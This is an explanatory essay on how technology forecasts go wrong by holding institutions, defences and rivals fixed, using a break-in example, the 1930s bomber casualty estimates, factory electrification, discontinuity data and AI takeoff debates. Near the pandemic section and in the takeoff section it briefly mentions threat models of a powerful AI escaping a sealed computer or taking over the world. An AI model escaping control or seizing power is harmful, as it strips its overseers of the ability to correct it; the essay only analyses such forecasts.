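# Forecasting discontinuous technologies: the bias of judging them against today's institutions, defences and rivals

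## What a technology forecast leaves fixed, and how that biases it

Technology forecasting means estimating what a technology will be able to do at some future date, how widely people will use it, and what will change as a result. Governments use these estimates to plan defence or education, and companies use them to decide what to build. Methods include surveying experts, extending measured trends and running prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes.

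Many forecasts have two steps. The forecaster estimates how capable a technology will be in, say, ten years, and then works out what a technology that capable would do to jobs, crime or the balance between states. The second step needs a picture of the world around the technology, and it is easy to use today's world, with its laws, workplaces and defences, and with rivals who own only what they own now. In ten years much of that will have changed, partly because of the technology itself. So even a forecaster who predicts the technology's capability exactly can greatly overestimate or underestimate its effects.

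### Capability, deployment and effect

To judge whether a forecast is biased, one has to know what it predicts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, separates three events that AI forecasters often conflate. A *capability* exists once some system can do a given task, probably inside the company that built it. *Deployment* comes when people build the capability into products or their work routines. *Societal transformation*, the review's term, begins when the capability measurably changes productivity, employment, national security or the relations between states. *Effect* here means any change of that sort, large or small.

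Much apparent disagreement between forecasts comes from confusing the date a capability arrives with the date its effects do. Sarma and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. If a researcher predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major impact on labour until 2045, both may be correct, as the review points out, because the researcher has dated a capability and the economist an effect. Testing, selling, regulating and retraining could fill the fifteen years between the two dates. The choice of term can also hide the difference. "Transformative AI", which is another common target of forecasts, means AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, so a date for it is a date for an effect, even if the forecaster discusses computing power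 in reaching it.

It is unclear how long the gaps between the stages will last. Electrification took decades to show up in American manufacturing productivity, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and sufficiently capable AI systems might help deploy themselves. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise against assuming that historical gaps will hold for AI. Serious effects can also come before wide deployment, since one group with a dangerous capability and a reason to use it may be enough. For this reason, the review ties safety and security measures to capability but lets labour policy follow economic indicators.

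Sorting forecasts by stage does not settle every dispute. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions about AI. Sorting also takes care, because forecasts for two similar stages can differ widely. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. They asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. These dates are 69 years apart, though they ought to be close together because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

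Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so both asked about capability. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but one of their suggestions is that some respondents read adoption into the occupations question despite its wording. Two other differences may also have contributed. Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the occupations question followed a series of questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made people more cautious. Sarma and colleagues also read adoption into the occupations question when they describe the later date as one that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". The survey did not ask when adoption would happen, so 2116 is not a forecast of it.

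### Jumps and large effects

A *discontinuity* is a jump in a measured trend well beyond what past progress implied. Forecasters who extend trends cannot predict one, because their method assumes continuity. Sarma and colleagues list this among the method's main limits, and it applies to sudden plateaus as much as to breakthroughs.

Gradual progress can also have a large effect. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of how well AI models performed on more than 6,000 text-based work tasks. They found little evidence of "crashing waves", abrupt leaps on narrow sets of tasks. Progress was mostly a "rising tide", continuous and broad. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the models' success rate rose from roughly 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70 per cent by the third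 quarter of 2025. If the trend persists, Mertens and colleagues expect models to complete most text-based tasks at minimally sufficient quality 88 to 97 per cent of the time by 2030. That would put most written office work within reach of software. The figures measure only capability on text-based tasks, so they don't show how many offices will hand the work over.

Smooth progress can produce an abrupt effect. Suppose an insurer cannot rely on a claims tool until it is right 95 per cent of the time. The tool's accuracy may rise slowly for six years, and in the seventh the insurer may go from not using it to using it for nearly every claim. Conversely, a laboratory breakthrough can change little if nobody can afford the result or the law forbids it.

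The same care is needed with *takeoff*, the usual word for the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Sarma and colleagues report two ways of measuring it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. The researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if economic output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. If a laboratory improved its systems very quickly but released none of them, takeoff might be nearly over by Bostrom's measure before it had begun by Christiano's.

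### The error in symbols

A technology's *background* is everything around it that shapes its effect. This includes institutions such as courts, schools and regulators; defences; rivals; people's habits; and what economists call *complements*, the things a technology needs to be fully useful, such as a redesigned factory, a skill or a law. The background also contains *bottlenecks*, or weak links, which are necessary steps that improve slowly and so limit the whole process. For example, even if a hospital reads scans in seconds, its patients still have to wait for a free surgeon.

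The systems around a technology change as it arrives. *Diffusion* is the spread of the technology among users and uses over time. *Absorption* is broader and includes anything surrounding systems do with a capability that changes its effect, whether they adopt it, resist it, counter it or reorganise around it. A bank that never buys a new hacking tool but rebuilds its network because of it has absorbed the tool in this sense.

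Now write C(t) for the capability at time t, B(t) for the background at time t, and f for the relation that turns the two into an effect. The effect is

E(t) = f(C(t), B(t)).

A forecaster who makes the *fixed-background assumption* estimates the future capability's effect as if it met today's background. With 0 for today, the forecast is

F(t) = f(C(t), B(0)).

The error is F(t) − E(t). Because C(t) appears in both expressions, the error remains even if the forecast of the technology is perfect. It disappears only if the background stays the same in the respects that matter, or if its changes happen to cancel out. A positive error means that the forecaster expected too large an effect, and a negative one too small. The sign depends on how the background responds. In a field where the response nearly always goes one way, forecasters who ignore it will repeatedly err in the same direction,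 so their bias has a known sign, though no one sign holds for every field.

In an invented example, attackers make 1,000 attempts a year to break into a group of companies, and 5 per cent succeed, which gives 50 break-ins. A new tool would raise the success rate to 40 per cent against today's defences. The fixed-background forecast, which assumes that defences and the number of attempts stay the same, is therefore 400 break-ins a year.

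| Invented case | Attempts | Success rate | Break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Forecast: new tool, today's defences | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |
| Defenders close three quarters of the openings | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| The same defences, ten times the attempts | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 |

Defenders can also run the tool on their own systems. Suppose they use it to find and close three quarters of the openings. The success rate falls from 40 to 10 per cent, and the year ends with 100 break-ins, a quarter of the forecast. That is twice as many as before the tool existed, so a forecast can exaggerate the harm and still be right that things will get worse. But if the tool also makes attacks so cheap that attackers try ten times as often, 1,000 attempts succeed against the same defences, two and a half times the forecast.

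If defenders close all but a share r of the openings and attackers multiply their attempts by m, the true number is m × r times the forecast. The forecast is therefore too high when m × r is below one and too low when it is above one. If a quarter of the openings remain and attempts rise fourfold, the forecast of 400 is exactly right, although the forecaster foresaw neither change. A single correct forecast is thus weak evidence that the method behind it was sound.

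The number of break-ins also depends on how quickly each side responds. If attackers step up their attempts at once and defenders need a year for repairs, 40 per cent of the 10,000 attempts in the first year succeed, giving 4,000 break-ins. The number falls to the 1,000 in the table only in the second year, so a forecast of just the eventual level would miss the worst year.

### Routes to error

In the example, both the defences and the attackers' behaviour changed. Other conditions can change too, including what rivals are able to do. A company or an army with a new tool keeps its lead only until competitors have something similar, so forecasts that hold rivals fixed overestimate the leader's lasting gain. Forecasts that leave out better defences likewise overestimate harm, as in the 1930s predictions of what bombers would do to cities.

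A forecast underestimates a technology's benefits if it leaves out the complementary changes that the technology needs to work well. The first electric motors, for example, were installed in factories laid out for steam, and a forecaster who judged them there would have underestimated their benefit in factories redesigned for electricity. Ignoring changes in behaviour can bias a forecast in either direction. People avoid a danger once they learn of it, so it does less harm than forecast. They also give a tool more important work as they come to trust it, which increases both its benefits and the harm from its failures.

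Institutions can also weaken. A regulator may lose its budget, a newspaper its readers, or a court the public's confidence, and the technology may be part of the reason. An office that can handle a hundred complaint letters a day may stop working if it receives ten thousand, most of them written by machines. A forecaster who assumes the office will still catch abuses because it catches them today will underestimate the harm.

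The opposite error is to let the world adapt while holding the technology fixed, which in symbols is f(C(0), B(t)). In the example of the companies, a security planner might expect defenders to close three quarters of the openings, and so predict 100 break-ins. Meanwhile, developers release a better version of the tool, which succeeds in 30 per cent of attempts even against the improved defences, and the year ends with 300 break-ins. Economists who estimate the effects of AI by assuming it will not improve further risk the same error, though some make this assumption deliberately, to see how much would follow from present systems alone.

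That last qualification applies to fixed-background estimates too. A *conditional forecast* is a forecast of an outcome on the supposition that some other event has happened, and "400 break-ins if nobody changes anything" is a good one. A company deciding whether to pay for repairs needs that estimate because it shows what would happen without them. The estimate is still useful if the company then makes the repairs and the 400 break-ins never happen. It becomes misleading when somebody drops the "if" and reports it as what will happen. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters build their questions around conditions, because a decision-maker can learn little from a bare probability about whether a particular action would change it.

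### Why the background drops out of view

Most people who forecast a technology's effects know that the world will change. Research on *focalism* offers one explanation of why they don't use that knowledge. In *Focalism*, Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000) use the term for the habit of concentrating on one future event and neglecting the other things that will happen around it. They studied predictions about happiness. People tend to overestimate how long a victory or a disappointment will affect them, and the researchers suspected that this happens because people imagine the event in isolation.

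They tested the idea on 27 University of Virginia students who followed the university's football team. About two months before a game in November 1996, the students rated their current happiness on a nine-point scale and predicted how happy they would be on the day of the game and on each of the next three days if the team won and if it lost. Before predicting, a randomly chosen group filled in a "diary" for the Monday after the game. These students estimated how many hours they would spend on ordinary activities such as classes, meals and seeing friends, and wrote down what they expected to be doing in each of the 24 hours. The other students made their predictions without filling in a diary.

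Virginia won, and the next day the students reported how happy they were. Those without the diary had predicted a level 1.43 points above their starting point but were 0.14 below it, an overestimate of about 1.6 points. Those with the diary had predicted 0.08 above and were 0.54 below, an overestimate of about 0.6. The evidence that the diary reduced the error is weak because there were so few students. The direct test was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), although a narrower test of the pattern that Wilson and colleagues had predicted was. There is stronger evidence that a diary makes predictions more moderate, because this also happened in a separate experiment with 88 fans and in others about imagined news events.

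The students learned nothing new from the diary, because they already knew they would have classes on Monday. Similarly, a security analyst who expects an attack tool to meet today's defences usually knows that software gets updated.

*Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) comes closer to the case of technology than *Focalism* does, because it studied a defence that the harm itself sets off, as an attack sets off a software repair. In *Focalism*, the other events only compete with the football game for attention. *Immune Neglect* found that when something bad happens, people reinterpret it in ways that make it hurt less. Because they are mostly unaware of doing this, they leave it out of their predictions and expect to suffer for longer than they do.

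Windschitl, Kruger and Simms (2003), in *The Influence of Egocentrism and Focalism on People's Optimism in Competitions*, asked 89 students to imagine that they wanted to finish in the top half of a class, and to rate how various events would affect their chances. In one, the instructor gave everyone an exam normally meant for graduate students. A harder exam for all cannot lower the average student's chance of finishing in the top half, yet 70 students thought it would hurt their own chances, 17 saw no effect and 2 thought it would help. On average, the students even expected their chances to fall if the instructor took ten points off everyone's score. They gave too little thought to how the change would affect their competitors. A general who counts the gains from a new weapon but forgets that the enemy can buy it too makes a similar mistake.

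The effects of a technology available to everyone don't necessarily cancel out. Windschitl and colleagues point out that a shared circumstance can affect competitors unequally. Free airtime for every candidate, for example, may help an unknown more than an incumbent. A tool that both attackers and defenders have may likewise favour one side, and which side it favours depends on the tool and its users.

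It is uncertain how far these findings apply to technology forecasting. The participants were judging their own feelings and chances. Students thought about football games and grades, and Gilbert and colleagues studied, among others, assistant professors predicting how a tenure decision would affect them and voters in an election for governor. None of them estimated the effect of a machine on an economy. Professional forecasters may also reasonably hold the background fixed because they have no good model of how it will change and prefer an assumption that everyone can see. And in most of these studies people expected too much of the event they were focusing on, so focalism explains exaggerated forecasts better than it explains why nobody predicted the 1,000 break-ins.

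### An example from the pandemic

The same omission occurs in forecasts unrelated to technology. In *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, an online retrospective, a forecaster looks back on predictions about the spread of Covid. The forecaster had expected countries with and without lockdowns to differ much more than they did. The predictions did not account for people changing their behaviour without an order. People read about crowded hospitals, heard that acquaintances were ill, and stayed at home. Lockdowns saved fewer lives than the forecaster had assumed, but they also cost the economy less, since many people would have kept their distance anyway.

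The author calls the future implied by the original predictions "incongruent" because hospitals would be overflowing and everyone would know somebody with the virus, yet restaurants would be as full as ever. Each number in such a forecast may look reasonable, and the inconsistency appears only when one tries to describe an ordinary day in that world. The author therefore recommends writing out detailed scenarios alongside the calculations. A reader who commented on the piece uses the term "sleepwalk bias" for the underlying tendency to underestimate how much people will react to dangers they can see.

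This is one person's account of their own mistakes, and the author admits that hindsight may make what they missed look more obvious than it was. In the pandemic, people's reactions had reduced the danger, but the account also includes an error in the opposite direction. Early discussions of AI risk gave much attention to whether a powerful system could escape from a sealed computer and reach the internet. The author had not foreseen that companies would release gradually improving systems for profit and connect them to the internet themselves, removing a barrier that the earlier discussions had taken for granted.

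## What past forecasts and past technologies show

For older technologies, we can compare what people expected with what happened. In the 1930s, British officials made written estimates of how many people bombers would kill, and these were far too high. American factory owners made something close to the opposite mistake with the electric motor, taking decades to find its main benefit.

### The bomber

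On 10 November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister who was then a senior minister, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". He had good technical reasons. The newest bombers had several engines and streamlined bodies, and single-engined fighters struggled to catch them. Lookouts and listening devices gave only a few minutes' warning, so the bombs would fall before the fighters could climb high enough to attack.

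The bomber kept this advantage for only a few years. Baldwin had judged the bombers of the next war against the fighters of 1932. Designers applied the same engineering to fighters, which could soon overtake the fastest bombers again, and radar gave fighter pilots time to reach them.

Hospital planners needed estimates of wartime bombing, which Richard Titmuss later traced through government files for the official history of the Second World War. *The Expected Attack* (Titmuss, 1950) explains that the Air Staff, the senior planners of the Royal Air Force, started from the German raids of 1917 and 1918, the worst of which dropped three tons of bombs on London. In 1924 they thought an enemy might drop 100 tons on the city in the first day of a war. By 1937 they estimated 644 tons a day, with perhaps 3,500 tons in the first 24 hours, and in 1939 the Air Ministry expected up to 700 tons a day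 for the first fortnight.

Officials estimated casualties by multiplying the tonnage of bombs by fifty, the number of dead and injured they expected from each ton. Titmuss's next chapter, *The Expected Consequences*, gives the best-known result. In 1937, while considering compensation for air-raid victims, the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated British war planning, assumed a sixty-day attack that might kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. At fifty casualties a ton, that implies 36,000 tons of bombs, or 600 tons a day.

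The mass attacks on London began only in September 1940, a year into the war. Between 40,000 and 43,000 civilians died in the eight months of the Blitz. The committee had allowed for about fourteen times as many deaths in a quarter of the time. Titmuss's *Arithmetic of Stress* shows that other estimates were little more accurate.

| | Pre-war estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Heaviest day's bombing of London | 3,500 tons | 1,184 tons, by the Germans' own claim |
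| Total bombing of London | Nearly 10,000 tons in a fortnight | Under 10,000 tons from piloted aircraft in the whole war |
| Dead and injured per ton | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20, in night raids on large cities |
| Civilian deaths in Britain | 600,000 in sixty days | About 60,000 in the whole war |
| Houses beyond repair | At least 500,000 in the first year | About 175,000 by May 1944 |

### Why the estimates were too high

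Much of the error came from poor data, and only part of it from holding the background fixed. The Air Staff based the figure of fifty casualties per ton on sixteen night raids on London, counting 1,088 casualties from about 21 tons of bombs. As Titmuss points out, the total included 130 casualties from British anti-aircraft shells and 28 from a rush for a shelter, and the official history of the air war put the weight of bombs at about 24.5 tons. These corrections reduce the ratio to 38. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the fifty had come from.

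In 1938 the Home Office raised the ratio to 72 casualties a ton, because of reports that 42 tons of bombs had caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona during the Spanish Civil War. About six months later it received figures for almost the whole of that war, which gave 17 casualties a ton. British cities later suffered casualties at about that rate. Titmuss could not tell from the files whether the new figure reached all the officials who needed it.

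The planners also misjudged the size and purpose of the German effort. The German government had no plan to open the war with an assault on London. Its aircraft dropped about 57,000 tons of bombs on the United Kingdom by December 1941, more than the 36,000 tons implied by the forecast of 600,000 deaths, but they did so over about a year and a half and across the country. According to the British figures Titmuss uses, only about 8,200 tons fell on the London region.

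Accuracy was another problem. In 1939 the Air Ministry thought that 27 aircraft flying at 20,000 feet could drop forty tons of bombs within a square a quarter of a mile across. For the Butt Report of August 1941, the best-known measurement of real night bombing, the civil servant David Bensusan-Butt compared 633 photographs taken from British bombers with their crews' claims. Of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target, only one in three had come within five miles of it, and over the industrial Ruhr only one in ten. German crews had shorter distances to fly and radio beams to guide them, so these proportions do not apply directly to the Blitz, but they do show how far planners in both air forces could overestimate bombing accuracy.

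All these mistakes concern the weapon and the enemy's plans for it, and they would have made the forecast wrong even if British defences had never changed. The fixed-background errors concern fighters, radar, shelters and evacuation.

The Air Staff allowed for some defence, which Baldwin's phrase did not. They calculated that German bombers could carry 2,250 tons a day, took off a third for attacks on France, and made further deductions for fighters, ground defences, bad weather and accidents to reach 644 tons. But fighters guided by radar also reduced the bombers' accuracy, because heavy losses by day pushed the Germans into bombing at night, when crews found it harder to aim. Day raids caused about 50 per cent more casualties per ton than night raids, though this explains little of the gap between the figure of fifty and the actual rate, since the fifty came from night raids.

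Shelters and evacuation showed that the planners were wrong to assume fifty casualties for every ton of bombs, which treated the last day of a long attack like the first. Titmuss objects that a city under thousands of tons of bombs would empty as people fled, died or went to hospitals elsewhere, so each further ton would hit fewer people. The government was meanwhile planning to move people out of London. Even a short move helped, because the casualty rate fell steeply a few miles from the centre.

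In night raids on large cities, a ton of bombs killed four or five people. At that rate, the 36,000 tons in the forecast would have killed roughly 144,000 to 180,000 people, rather than 600,000. The rest of the forecast's error came from the pace, place and aim of the bombing. The lower casualty rate reflects both better data and real protection, and nobody can separate the two exactly. The later Barcelona figures suggest that better data would have removed most of the error due to the casualty rate, but Barcelona had shelters too, so those figures already include some adaptation. The bomber is therefore weaker evidence for the fixed-background bias than a comparison of 600,000 with 43,000 suggests.

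The estimates also helped bring about the measures that made them wrong. According to Titmuss, the picture of a devastating attack did more than anything else to shape Britain's emergency services. The forecast was still partly useful as an estimate of what an attack would do to an unprepared population.

The planners expected too many deaths from bombing and too few homeless people. Each ton of bombs damaged more houses than they had expected, and shelters could save people whose houses were destroyed. Officials had hardly prepared for survivors with nowhere to live. Titmuss calculates that a ton of bombs on a large city made an average of 80 people homeless temporarily and another 35 permanently. By June 1941, about 2.25 million people had lost their homes, either temporarily or permanently.

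They were also wrong about how people would behave. In 1938 a group of psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, which on the government's figures meant three to four million cases in six months. The London police asked for 17,000 soldiers to help control the expected flight from the city. Part of the evidence for these fears was that crowds had sheltered in Underground stations during the First World War, as many as 300,000 people on one night in February 1918. Titmuss questions whether this was panic, since people then had few other precautions. The expected mass breakdown did not happen, and sheltering in the Underground became routine in the Second World War.

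### Bombers after the Blitz

The evidence from the years after 1941 was mixed on whether defences catch up with the bomber. Somebody who studied it in 1941 might have concluded that they do. In August 1943 the Americans sent 376 bombers without long-range escorts to Schweinfurt and Regensburg in Germany, and lost 60 of them. In October they lost 77 out of 291. They then suspended such raids until February 1944, when fighters with enough range to protect the bombers became available. By the summer of 1945 American aircraft had destroyed many Japanese cities with ordinary explosive and incendiary bombs.

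Nuclear weapons changed what a defence had to achieve. With ordinary bombs, an air force must return repeatedly, so even modest losses add up. Over Germany in the winter of 1943–44, the British lost about 5 per cent of their bombers on each operation. At that rate, an aircraft had roughly one chance in five of surviving thirty operations. A defence that stops one bomber in twenty can wear down an air force but offers almost no protection against nuclear weapons, because one aircraft can destroy a city on its first flight.

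Guided missiles shifted the balance again. A British analysis in 1964 estimated that a bomber without countermeasures would meet six missiles on average, each with a 75 per cent chance of destroying it. A bomber that met exactly six would have about a one in 4,000 chance of surviving. Britain moved its nuclear weapons to submarines, whose missiles could avoid those defences. Whether Baldwin was right depends on the year and on whether "getting through" means that some bombers arrive or that enough arrive to decide a war.

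### The factory and the electric motor

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. As Devine (1983) describes in *From Shafts to Wires*, the shafts turned all day even when few machines were in use. If a shaft broke, every machine in the room might stop. Workers had to oil the system daily and tighten the belts as they stretched.

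American manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. Early adopters usually replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, belts and layout. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms with cheap power from a dam upriver. Other owners valued the cleanliness and steady speed of electric power. But the shafts still wasted energy through friction, and all of them had to turn whenever any machine was running. In 1891 steam was still cheaper for most factories that used a lot of power.

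In a lecture that year, the engineer Louis Bell praised electricity as a way of "transferring power from one point to another". He was thinking of how power could reach the factory, as were most owners. Devine explains that they had good reason, because the shafts and belts were already in place and owners who installed a motor had to change only one end of the system. Some older plants kept their shafts until the 1960s.

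The larger gain came when engineers gave each group of machines a motor and a short shaft, and later gave each machine its own motor. Machines with their own motors did not have to stand under a shaft, so factories could arrange them in the order of the work and spread them over a single storey, where earlier builders had stacked floors around one engine. Workers could also stop one machine for repair while the rest kept running.

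The switch to electric power in factories took about forty years. David (1990) reports in *The Dynamo and the Computer* that electric motors supplied only about 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery around 1900. They took roughly another two decades to reach half, and by 1929 their share was 78 per cent.

Productivity rose long after factories began using electric motors. In Devine's figures for American manufacturing, output per hour of work grew by 1.3 per cent a year before 1919 and 3.1 per cent a year afterwards. Output per unit of capital, which includes buildings and machinery, fell by half between 1879 and 1919, then rose by half in the next ten years. A forecaster in 1919 could have looked back on more than thirty years of electric motors in factories and seen little sign of the coming surge.

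David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the acceleration in productivity to a new kind of factory designed around electric power, which needed less fixed capital and produced more per worker. The dates fit this explanation, and Devine supports it with testimony from engineers and factory owners of the time. Neither the dates nor the testimony establishes how much of the acceleration came from motors alone, because managers were also reorganising production in other ways in the 1920s.

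No official left a numerical forecast for electric motors to compare with the 600,000 deaths. We infer that people underestimated motors from what owners did and what engineers like Bell wrote. A fixed-background forecast, which pictured the motor in a factory built for steam, would also have been roughly right for a long time. It would have described most American factories well in 1900 but badly by 1929. An enthusiast who in 1890 expected quick results from new layouts would have been right that the background would change but wrong about how long it would take.

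### New uses and old rivals

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg explained why even inventors misjudge how their inventions will be used. They usually set out to solve a particular problem in an existing system, so they see the result as a better part for that system. Early versions also work badly, and the most valuable uses often depend on other inventions that do not yet exist. Guglielmo Marconi expected radio to serve people whom wires could not reach, such as sailors, and did not foresee public broadcasting. The laser became important to telephone companies only once they had optical fibres that could carry its light over long distances.

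On this account, forecasters lack knowledge of the invention's complements. Rosenberg's examples are persuasive, but they are all inventions that succeeded. Inventors who expected too much of their work are easier to forget, so the examples cannot show that underestimation is more common than overestimation.

Forecasters can also misjudge the technology that a new one is meant to replace. The "sailing ship effect" is the improvement of an old technology in response to a new rival, named after the claim that competition from steamships led builders to make much better sailing ships. If the effect is common, a forecast that compares a new technology with today's version of the old one will overestimate how quickly the new one takes over. Gas lighting is a popular example. The gas mantle, a fabric mesh that glows brightly in a flame, appeared a few years after Edison's light bulb and helped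 gas compete with electricity for decades.

An improvement that follows a threat may have another cause. Carl Auer von Welsbach, who invented the gas mantle, was a chemist studying rare earth elements and had no gas company to protect. Critics make a similar point about sailing ships, which builders were improving before steamers could compete on long routes. Iron hulls and wire rigging also came from the same progress in metalworking that helped steamships. An old technology can improve while a new one spreads, and that is enough to make a forecast wrong, but it is much less certain that the threat usually causes the improvement.

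### How often technologies jump

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, tries to find out how often a technology departs sharply from its past course, which individual cases cannot show. It covers 38 trends, from the length of bridges to the strength of chess programs.

The researchers measured each discontinuity in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If the record is now 800, the extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress. Only five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers called a jump "large" if it was at least 100 years, and "robust" if they judged that the new point lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the old trend.

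The researchers found 88 jumps of ten years or more, of which 39 were large. Only 14 were both large and robust. These came from ten events and affected 12 of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent. The researchers chose trends they thought likely to contain jumps, so this share is not an estimate for technologies in general. They describe the result as something like an upper bound.

People are often wrong when they think a technology advanced in a jump. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, an online post, gives a separate list of technologies and its author's view of which had probably jumped. An AI Impacts researcher replied that the group had already investigated eight of them. The post rated seven of the eight as plausible big discontinuities and the other as a "maybe", but AI Impacts had found jumps in only three.

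A large jump can also have a small effect. The SS *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). This was equal to about 400 years of progress in ship size, but there was never enough traffic for the Far East voyages its designer planned, and the ship lost money for years. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in the First World War, could fire a shell 25 miles high, when the previous known record was about one mile. But its shells carried little explosive, and it was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. By contrast, AI Impacts found no jump in progress in reducing American syphilis deaths when penicillin arrived, and no robust jump from Eli Whitney's famous cotton gin.

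The choice of measure may be part of the explanation. Trends in particular features of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps, compared with 0.7 for the other trends. A designer can take one feature to an extreme by giving up others that customers or generals care about more. Even nuclear weapons, which released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as earlier explosives, were not clearly cheaper for the same explosive power. They were important because of other properties, such as fitting into a single aircraft.

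Some of the jumps came from gradual progress that crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes became steadily faster after 1903, but this did not affect the transatlantic speed record until one could fly across without stopping. When that happened in 1919, the average speed of the fastest crossing rose about fourfold. Intercontinental missiles followed a similar pattern in 1957, since a rocket must travel extremely fast to coast across an ocean. Grace suggests that someone following the progress of rockets could have predicted that jump. The lesson for forecasters is to track the requirement a technology has yet to meet, as well as the record it might break.

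Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, 14 had at least one such change at the same time as a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect faster progress afterwards, rather than the old rate from a higher starting point.

### Choosing the precedents

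One can cite the electric motor as evidence that AI will change society slowly, or nuclear weapons as evidence that the change will be sudden. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that the debate over AI's future consists largely of arguments like these. They distinguish "transformationalists", who think advanced AI will profoundly alter society, from "skeptics", who doubt that it can or will. They think the two camps disagree less about the technology itself than about philosophical questions, including how far ahead one can predict and what path technological change follows in the long run.

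Whether past technologies suggest that growth will level off can depend on what counts as one technology. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom Fisher and Severini discuss at length, accepts that any single technology grows quickly for a time and then levels off, but argues that new technologies keep replacing old ones, so progress as a whole stays exponential. The same historical facts can lead a forecaster to conclude that growth ends, if the precedent is the steam engine, or that it may appear to continue without limit, if the precedent is the whole series of machines that people have used for power.

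Fisher and Severini also recall the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a general "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal production was doubling. He later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier. His failure shows the danger of treating a trend as a law, but it is also an easy precedent for sceptics to cite, even though some people who expect a transformation claim much less than Adams did. Bostrom, for instance, expects one only if current trends continue and superintelligence is possible, and he treats both conditions as likely but not certain.

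Well-known cases are a biased sample. People retell the story of the bomber because the forecast was so wrong, and the story of the electric motor because the benefits came so late. Forecasts that turned out roughly right make duller stories. So even a long list of famous errors would not show how often forecasters are wrong, or in which direction. A researcher could reduce this bias by setting a rule for choosing cases before looking at the outcomes, and by including technologies that failed.

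A precedent can still be useful if forecasters identify which conditions produced its outcome and check whether they hold in the new case. For the bomber, it mattered whether a defence had to stop every attack or only enough of them to exhaust the attacker. For the electric motor, it mattered how much of a factory its owners had to rebuild before they saw the main benefit, and how long they were willing to keep the old factory.

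## The view that defences and rivals advance with the technology

Baldwin judged the bombers of the next war against the fighters of his own day. Some people who study AI think forecasts of very powerful systems often repeat his mistake by imagining one such system in a world that otherwise looks like the present. They expect weaker systems to come first, so by the time the very powerful one exists, its rivals and possible victims will have been using its predecessors and may be much harder to defeat.

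### The slightly worse version

The best-known argument for this view is Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Christiano argues that somebody will usually build a slightly worse version of a technology before the full version, because it is easier to build. He adds that a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would also transform the world, affecting economic growth and military power almost as much. If both claims are true, slightly weaker systems will already have changed the world by the time the most powerful ones arrive. He expected the gap between the two to last years, rather than months or decades. He thought other people were planning for a world much like that of 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive advantage.

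He argues that the prospect of profit keeps rivals close behind. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, somebody else could have raised half as much, trained an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and made huge profits in the meantime. An army could likewise spend less money earlier and use its head start against the eventual leader.

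Christiano holds this view with some doubt. He regards nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to the historical pattern. The blogger Scott Alexander, who summarised the debate in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

To make the disagreement measurable, Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles over one year. Output now doubles about every 25 years. To double in four, it would have to grow about 19 per cent a year, which everyone would notice.

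The online post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that the result depends on how quickly AI's own output grows, as well as on how gradually the technology develops. A reply to the post uses a simple model in which AI can fully replace human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output. The table holds human output at 100 and compares the reply's case, in which AI output triples every year, with one in which it grows faster.

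| Total output | AI output triples each year | AI output grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| Four years before the first one-year doubling | 101 | 100 |
| When that doubling begins | 200 | 112.5 |
| One year later | 400 | 225 |

If AI output triples each year, total output almost doubles in the four years before its first one-year doubling. A little growth in human output makes up the difference, so takeoff is slow. If AI output grows tenfold each year, the economy looks nearly normal until the last year before that one-year doubling. AI could improve gradually for decades and still fail the test for slow takeoff if its output multiplied fast enough once it became useful.

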